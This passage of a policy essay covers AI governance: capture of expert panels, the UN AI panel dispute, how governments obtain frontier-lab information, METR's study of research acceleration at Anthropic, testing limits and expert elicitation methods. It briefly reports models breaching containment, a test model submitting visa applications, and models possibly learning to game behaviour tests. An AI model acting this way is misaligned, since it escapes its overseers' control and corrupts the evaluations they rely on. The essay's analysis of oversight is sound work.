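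A standing panel should probably exclude current employees and large shareholders, admit former staff who publish declarations of interest, pay members for their time and question companies on the record. In an emergency, when a model is already causing damage, officials need to speak to the engineers who built it, whatever their interests.

### Capture through information

Regulatory capture happens when a public body is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery or even lying. Suppose a company tests its safeguards against 50 kinds of attack and stops 45. It then sends a panel the results for 30 of the attacks that the safeguards stopped. Every figure is accurate, but the panel will think that the safeguards always work, when they fail against one kind of attack in ten. Knowing that the company has a motive to hide failures doesn't help the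 panel much, because the panel can't tell which results are missing.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed when buyers can infer that a seller who withholds information is hiding bad news. Suppose a company runs 50 tests and publishes the results of 30. If an expert panel knows about all 50, it will assume that the other 20 went badly, so the company does better to publish any of those that went well. But this works only if the panel knows which tests exist, so panels should ask for a full list of the tests a company has run before they ask for any results.

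Tobacco research shows that a reviewer's industry ties can strongly predict their conclusion. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews of largely the same science. It found that 29 of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry may have sought out scientists who already agreed with it, but a government that chose its advisers from that group would still have been misled.

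The evidence on AI policy is thinner. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems governments discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics and 9 mentioned the management of information. These are the impressions of a small group, and they don't show how often the influence worked. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry. Companies facing new rules will naturally ask for more meetings, so the count shows unequal access but not its effect on the law.

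People who agree that capture is a danger draw opposite conclusions from it. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will probably shape any rules written to restrain them, so governments should write few new ones and rely on existing law. But the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would lead to weak AI regulation or none. If they are right, governments should scrutinize a decision not to legislate as closely as a new law.

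### The dispute over the UN panel

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticized the UN panel's preliminary report in detail a week after its release in July 2026. The panel's report named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. It gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and included no declarations of members' interests. Oweke had already pointed out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

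Their other complaints concern the science. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. It also gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. That emphasis may be right, but the panel doesn't explain in its report how it chose it. The critics want the panel to publish its methods, its disagreements and full declarations, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They also want governments to pool their donations and separate the panel from its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policies.

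The UN's published rules deal with outside instructions to the panel but do little about a member's own shares, employer or grants. The panel controls its own text, and the FAQ says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. According to the United Nations report, the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance, and members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

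In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and it doesn't show that any finding is wrong. But outsiders can't judge how much these ties matter without seeing the declarations of interest.

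Publishing the panel members' declarations of interest would take little effort. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. The Commission already publishes declarations for its own panel, including Bengio's. Disclosure also need not weaken an author's case. Tucker and colleagues' article mentions that Dignum sat on the UN body that first proposed the panel, and that the website publishing the criticism has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take both facts into account and still find the arguments strong.

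### Executives at the G7, and panels without practitioners

Company leaders can also advise governments outside expert panels. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with G7 leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. Weeks later, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission whose members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

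*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) described the G7 lunch as a conversation between "the powerful and the more powerful", and contrasted it with the UN panel. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded, so the criticism comes from someone with ties to the industry. The lunch did have advantages, because executives can make commitments that a scientist can't, and leaders could question them directly. But nobody at the table had the job of checking their answers. The leaders' final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks. There is no evidence that the executives caused the omission, though a published record of the lunch would have helped to settle the question.

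A panel with no practitioners may rely on outdated information. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so academics may not learn of a new ability or a failed safeguard for months. They may also not know which questions to ask, and a company witness can then answer every question truthfully without mentioning the problem that worries the company's own engineers.

The EU is now trying to get this knowledge without appointing company staff. Its scientific panel held a special meeting in October on incidents where models escaped human control, and then helped the AI Office write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed as a result. Asking for every case leaves a company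 less room to choose what to report. Panel members who have worked at such companies are more likely to notice if a company leaves something out of an answer.

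## Getting the facts that AI companies hold

The EU's AI Office can legally require AI companies to answer its questions, while most governments can only ask. To judge a frontier model, an assessor needs to test it before release, preferably with its safety filters off, and to see the company's own test results, including the bad ones. The assessor also needs incident records, usage data, and the company's plans for its next model. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and victims may notice an incident before the company does, but the company holds nearly everything else.

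Governments can't get all of this information through any single route. Testing before release can't produce data on public use, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Plans for the next model are probably the hardest to get, since they are in internal forecasts and computing budgets that companies keep from competitors.

| Route | What an assessor learns | How soon | What the company can withhold | Position in December 2026 |
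|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements (UK) | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Usually before release | Anything, including the model | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's agreements (US) | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Up to 30 days before early release, under the order | Anything, including the model | Voluntary |
| AI Act (EU) | Documents, test results, serious incidents, access to the model | When the AI Office asks, or soon after an incident | Little that the office may lawfully request | Enforceable since August 2026 |
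| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Incidents it judges not to be critical | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | An outside auditor's findings | Once a year | Depends on the auditor's access | Takes effect in January 2027, audits start in 2028 |
| METR's study of Anthropic | How far AI speeds up the company's research | After eleven weeks of work | Any non-public detail, from the published version | Published in November 2026 |

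### Britain's 17 days without early access

AISI gets models through agreements with the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and says AISI would need new legislation to compel a company to share a model.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

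The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared their models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes it as saying that American agencies should review the models first "because they're American companies". Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object, and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

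On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that the US was softening its position on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been somewhat longer or shorter.

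The American request was defensible, because a model that is very good at hacking is worth stealing, and each extra organisation that receives it adds a place where thieves could get it. But the episode showed that British testing depends on the company and its home government, neither of which Britain controls. A British law could bind the company by making tests a condition of selling a model in the country. It would do less about the home government's influence, because a company facing conflicting demands might obey Washington and release the model late in Britain, or not at all.

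### Executive Order 14409 and CAISI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the 30-day scheme, on 2 June 2026. Agencies first develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

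Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Thirty days is enough to run standard tests and repeat any that give worrying results, but it leaves little time to build a new test for an unexpected ability or to check that the company has fixed the problems testers found.

In return for taking part in the scheme, companies are covered by rules on secrecy and the protection of intellectual property (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing" (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

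The scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice. TechTarget doubts that companies that sell to federal agencies, or want to, can freely refuse. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a scramble to join the trusted partners under rules that outsiders didn't understand. Such informal pressure may get the government more access than the order promises, but companies can't appeal against it, and it leaves no public record of what officials asked for or learned.

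CAISI has separate voluntary agreements to test models before release, with a focus on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). These agreements fill a gap in the order, which selects models by their cyber abilities and so could miss one that is dangerous mainly in biology. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the public learns little from either arrangement.

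American officials want incident reports too. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan reports. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force had no new rule to enforce, and Trump called the accord he had signed with AI executives in September "morally binding".

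### What companies must disclose by law

The EU can compel AI companies to disclose more than any other government can. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The office can start with an informal discussion and then send a formal request for information that states its purpose and sets a deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the ordinary software interface or deeper access, including to source code.

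A company that refuses to answer, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, which removes much of the usual reason for refusing to answer.

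These powers leave a gap for models that companies use only internally, because the Act is built around models placed on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing before that. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one such model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for the best earlier model. Anthropic's report on it came out in August and covered the position on 15 July. British and American schemes that count back from a release date have the same gap, because they never take effect for a model that the company doesn't release.

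From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, already in force, allows 15 days for such reports. A report within three days gives a state time to warn hospitals or other developers, but it may be wrong, so officials will need to ask for corrections later. The company first decides whether an incident was critical, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. A company that feared bad publicity more than the fine might be tempted to decide that an incident was not critical.

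An independent auditor can look for incidents that a company never reported and compare what staff did with what the company promised. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. However, the audits don't start until 2028, and a yearly audit is slow for an industry in which a company could release a model and replace it before the auditor's report came out.

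Britain has no equivalent of any of these laws. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commons science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister thought them adequate (House of Commons letter of 4 September).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Independent assessors can sometimes see more than governments do. The fullest example so far is METR's study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

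The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which is nearly three years of progress in one at the earlier pace. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

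METR estimated a figure of about two for well-specified tasks and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but its estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration is closer to an informed guess. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

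Outsiders cannot check most of the key evidence because it is redacted, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions cover estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the argument from benchmarks, but the public record for that is also thin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

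Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR is more cautious. It says that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The public can't see this evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgment on the part of the question that depended most on judgment.

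Companies don't always redact this much. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, and gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed almost nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Details of how to speed up research are probably worth more to a competitor than details of AI misbehaviour, which may explain the difference.

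Even with the redactions, METR found things that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a large gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions were accurate, but a minister who read only the public one would probably not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

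METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but added that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, finding that a small staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for agreeing to outside review that could embarrass it.

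METR's position is still awkward. It lists five large AI companies that have given it access and free use of their models, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Since October, six METR employees have been working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They will learn more there than from documents, but they may find it harder to stay critical of people they see every day.

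### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some facts. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a description of how attackers got past a safeguard can help other attackers. Anthropic's worry about imitators also has some merit, because a report meant to warn about acceleration could have caused more of it.

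Confidentiality can also make companies more open. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, and Anthropic would probably have shared much less if everything METR saw was going to be published. Medicines regulators similarly read manufacturing details that the public never sees.

Anthropic alone decided what to redact, though, and that is harder to defend. A company with this power can remove embarrassing information and give the same reason it would give for removing a trade secret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that publication is the main way AI companies learn about each other's safety work, because sharing it privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also wants outsiders to be able to judge the evaluators, since they can't tell whether an investigation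 was careful or friendly to the company if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, giving the same commercial reasons as before, but accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, under the same title).

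Byrne has the stronger argument, because White gave reasons against publishing the report and Byrne had stopped asking for that. Anthropic might answer that committees leak and that MPs would struggle to interpret the data, but MPs could read the report in a room without phones, with help from a technical adviser whom both sides accept. Congress has more leverage over an American company, and Mowshowitz suggests that it should subpoena the full report. For future studies, governments could let the company propose redactions and have someone else, perhaps a regulator bound to secrecy, decide on them.

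### Passed tests and missing tests

Even with full access, an assessor could not certify a model as safe, partly because tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day. The tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the problem at least once, assuming the test tasks resemble the real ones.

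Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is misleading. Testers may miss the prompt or tools that bring out an ability, and an attacker may find them a month later. A model may also behave well because it has learned what tests look like. Cotra notes that companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. A result also applies only to the version tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. A test that finds a dangerous ability or bad behaviour is usually stronger evidence than one that finds neither, because it shows that the model is capable of it.

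An assessor who could not run a test should report that as prominently as they would report a failure. METR did this with a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR reported both the plan for the check and the reason it produced no result. Readers therefore know that the question is open. If METR had omitted the check, many would have assumed that someone had looked and found no problem.

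Pass rates can also mislead when some tests were not run. If an assessor plans 40 tests, runs 30, and the model passes 27, it is true that "the model passed 90% of tests", but the rate across all 40 could be anywhere from 68%, if the model would have failed the ten missing tests, to 93%, if it would have passed them. The report should give that range, list the ten tests, and state who prevented them and why. The reason matters because a refusal doesn't always suggest that the model would have done badly. In September AISI missed tests partly because of a request from the White House, and a minister could not infer from that request how the model would have done.

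## Turning experts' judgments into risk estimates

Even a government with full access to test results would lack most of the numbers it needs. AISI can measure how often a model completes a cyberattack in a laboratory, but nobody can know in advance how many hospitals criminals will use it to attack next year. Experts have to estimate such numbers, and their estimates depend partly on how the government asks for them.

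Governments usually ask experts for their judgments in a meeting, which is a poor way to get an estimate. Suppose eight experts meet to estimate the chance that criminals will use a frontier model to shut down a British hospital within a year. The most senior speaks first and says 5%. A junior engineer who thought the chance was 20% may say 10%, or say nothing, because the senior expert reviews her grant applications. The minutes then record broad agreement on about 5%.

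The first number spoken also influences people who have no reason to defer to anyone, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Experts who avoid numbers may agree on a word but mean different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

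### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American institute that worked for the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get expert opinion without a meeting. A facilitator sends every expert the same question, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone the median (the middle answer), the spread and the reasons, without names. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing, usually after two to four rounds. The final median is the group's estimate.

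In an early trial, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The experts may have learned from each other's reasons or got tired of defending an unusual answer, and we can't tell which from the numbers. Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but every expert still sees the group's median and may anchor on it.

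The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that brings back discussion but doesn't require agreement. Each expert first studies the evidence alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Naming the extremes first makes people less likely to settle on one number and give too narrow a range around it. The experts then discuss each other's estimates and make a second estimate in private, and a facilitator combines the results mathematically.

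Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. If one expert in the hospital example is counting any theft of patient records and another is counting only closed wards, ten minutes of discussion would reveal the difference, while under Delphi they might exchange written reasons for weeks without noticing it.

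### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight, although some experts are much better than others at judging what they don't know. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, devised a method, usually called the classical model, that tests this ability and weights the experts accordingly.

The analyst first writes test questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. A cyber security panel might have to estimate how many of 200 hospitals failed a recent security inspection. For each question, each expert gives three numbers that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. These numbers divide the scale into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5%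 in the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the results depart from that pattern:

Calibration = 1 − F(2N·I(s,p))

Here N is the number of test questions, p is the expected pattern (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and s is the share of true answers that fell in each interval. I(s,p) is the relative entropy, the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals. It is zero when the two patterns match and grows as they diverge. F is the chi-square distribution function with 3 degrees of freedom, which turns the mismatch into a probability. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

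With ten questions, it works out like this:

| True answers in each interval | I(s,p) | 2N·I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.178 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 1.363 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The expert in the top row has the best score possible with ten questions, since 5% of ten is half an answer and an exact match is impossible. The expert in the bottom row was badly overconfident, giving ranges that contained only two of the ten true answers when they should have contained nine.

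The second row shows why calibration isn't enough. An expert could get that score with absurdly wide ranges, such as "between 0 and 200 hospitals". So the model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes how the two scores combine to give each expert's weight. In Cooke's usual version, the analyst multiplies them, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence even if their ranges were twice as informative as everyone else's.

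Experts often do poorly on such tests. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Combining the experts' judgments with weights based on performance gave results that were, overall, more accurate and more informative than weighting them equally. When analysts set the weights using some test questions and checked them on the rest, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

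In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), combining experts' full ranges with performance weights improved predictions by 43% over simply averaging their best guesses. Combining the ranges with equal weights still improved them by 29%. A government that doesn't have the resources for test questions can therefore get most of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and weighting them equally.

Hanea and Nane call the model "fairly demanding" because good test questions are hard to write. Scores based on ten questions also depend heavily on luck. Moving one answer from a middle interval to the lowest, as in the table's third row, cuts the score from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooke, who invented the model, co-wrote both of these evaluations, so independent tests would carry more weight.

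For AI, the main problem is finding test questions close enough to the risk being estimated. A cyber security panel can find plenty, but a panel on losing control of AI cannot, because no such event has happened. An expert who forecasts next year's benchmark scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

### Combining 1%, 3% and 10%

Even if analysts weight every expert equally, they have to choose how to combine the estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a serious AI-enabled attack at 1%, 3% and 10%. The mean is 4.7%, the median is 3%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. To get the last figure, the analyst turns each probability into odds (1 to 99, 3 to 97 and 1 to 9), multiplies the three, takes the cube root, and turns the result back into a probability.

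If the attack would cost £10 billion, the expected yearly loss is about £470 million using the mean of the experts' judgments and £300 million using the median. The first figure is more than 50% higher, even though both are based on the same judgments.

The choice matters more when one expert is much more worried than the rest. If the third expert says 40% instead of 10%, the mean jumps to 14.7%, the geometric mean of odds rises to 5.6% and the median stays at 3%. The mean makes sense if any of the three might be right and nobody can tell which. The median limits the effect of one careless or extreme answer, but it also limits the effect of one expert's well-founded alarm. The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 1% to 2% as roughly doubling the risk, which suits small probabilities, but a single answer very close to zero can drag it down.

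An analyst who chooses among these methods after seeing the experts' answers can pick the result a minister would like. Panels should therefore choose the method beforehand and publish the individual estimates, so that anyone can recalculate the result.

### From benchmark scores to a risk estimate

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI might help criminals. They divided an attack on a large company into six parts: the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting in, the chance of then creating and installing working malware, the chance of achieving the aim, and the damage. Multiplying the six gives the expected yearly loss. For example, if criminals make 100 attempts a year in total, the three chances are 20%, 25% and 30%, and each success does £10 million of damage, the expected loss is £15 million a year. If AI raises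 the chance of creating and installing the malware from 25% to 50%, the expected loss doubles to £30 million.

The study estimated only the malware step. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from hacking competitions. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed if that task was the hardest their AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

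Forecasters in another study put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

This was a pilot, and the numbers are weak. Only seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread what they were estimating. Everyone also started from the same 25% figure, which may have pulled their estimates towards it. The method still gave a minister more than a benchmark score alone would, because it linked the score to a harm. It also showed which future result would be most worrying. That result wasn't far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% during 2025.

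*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to full risk models, which have tens of parameters. Experts must estimate each parameter at five levels of AI capability. With 20 parameters and two rounds, each expert makes 200 estimates, so the experts work separately over a longer period. They may well become less careful as they go.

In a larger study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts had not expected a model to match the virologists before 2030,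 but one had already done so by the time the study came out.

The fivefold rise is more useful to a government than either percentage. Nobody can check the 0.3% estimate because there is no record of such epidemics to compare it with. But the experts identified in advance a test result that would make them much more worried, and a government can watch for that result.

### Large panels on AI catastrophe

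The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has run the largest panels on AI risk. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 people. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

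The two groups' estimates still differed eightfold after months of argument, which suggests that they weren't only missing each other's evidence. Their track records don't show which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. It finds almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and belief in any long-term risk. Weighting the forecasters by their scores, as Cooke's model does, would therefore not have settled the dispute about extinction.

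The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its launch with 339 experts. In the survey of May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, separately for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at most things.

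| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous fast progress would be. A single estimate would hide that distinction. A minister who expects slow progress can read the first column. But the scenarios contain their own assumptions about AI progress. One critic of the survey thought even the slow scenario was too optimistic about household robots, and experts who find both scenarios implausible have no suitable column for their answers.

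Risk estimates also depend heavily on definitions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could accurately report from the same survey either that most experts expect a major AI disaster or that they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1–5%.

The wording of a survey question misled even the institute's own staff, who wrote in an earlier report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who saw no chance of rapid progress, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the text, but nobody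 can now tell which question each expert thought they were answering. A trial run in which a few experts explained their answers aloud would probably have caught the problem.

### How past forecasts of AI have scored

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
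| Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
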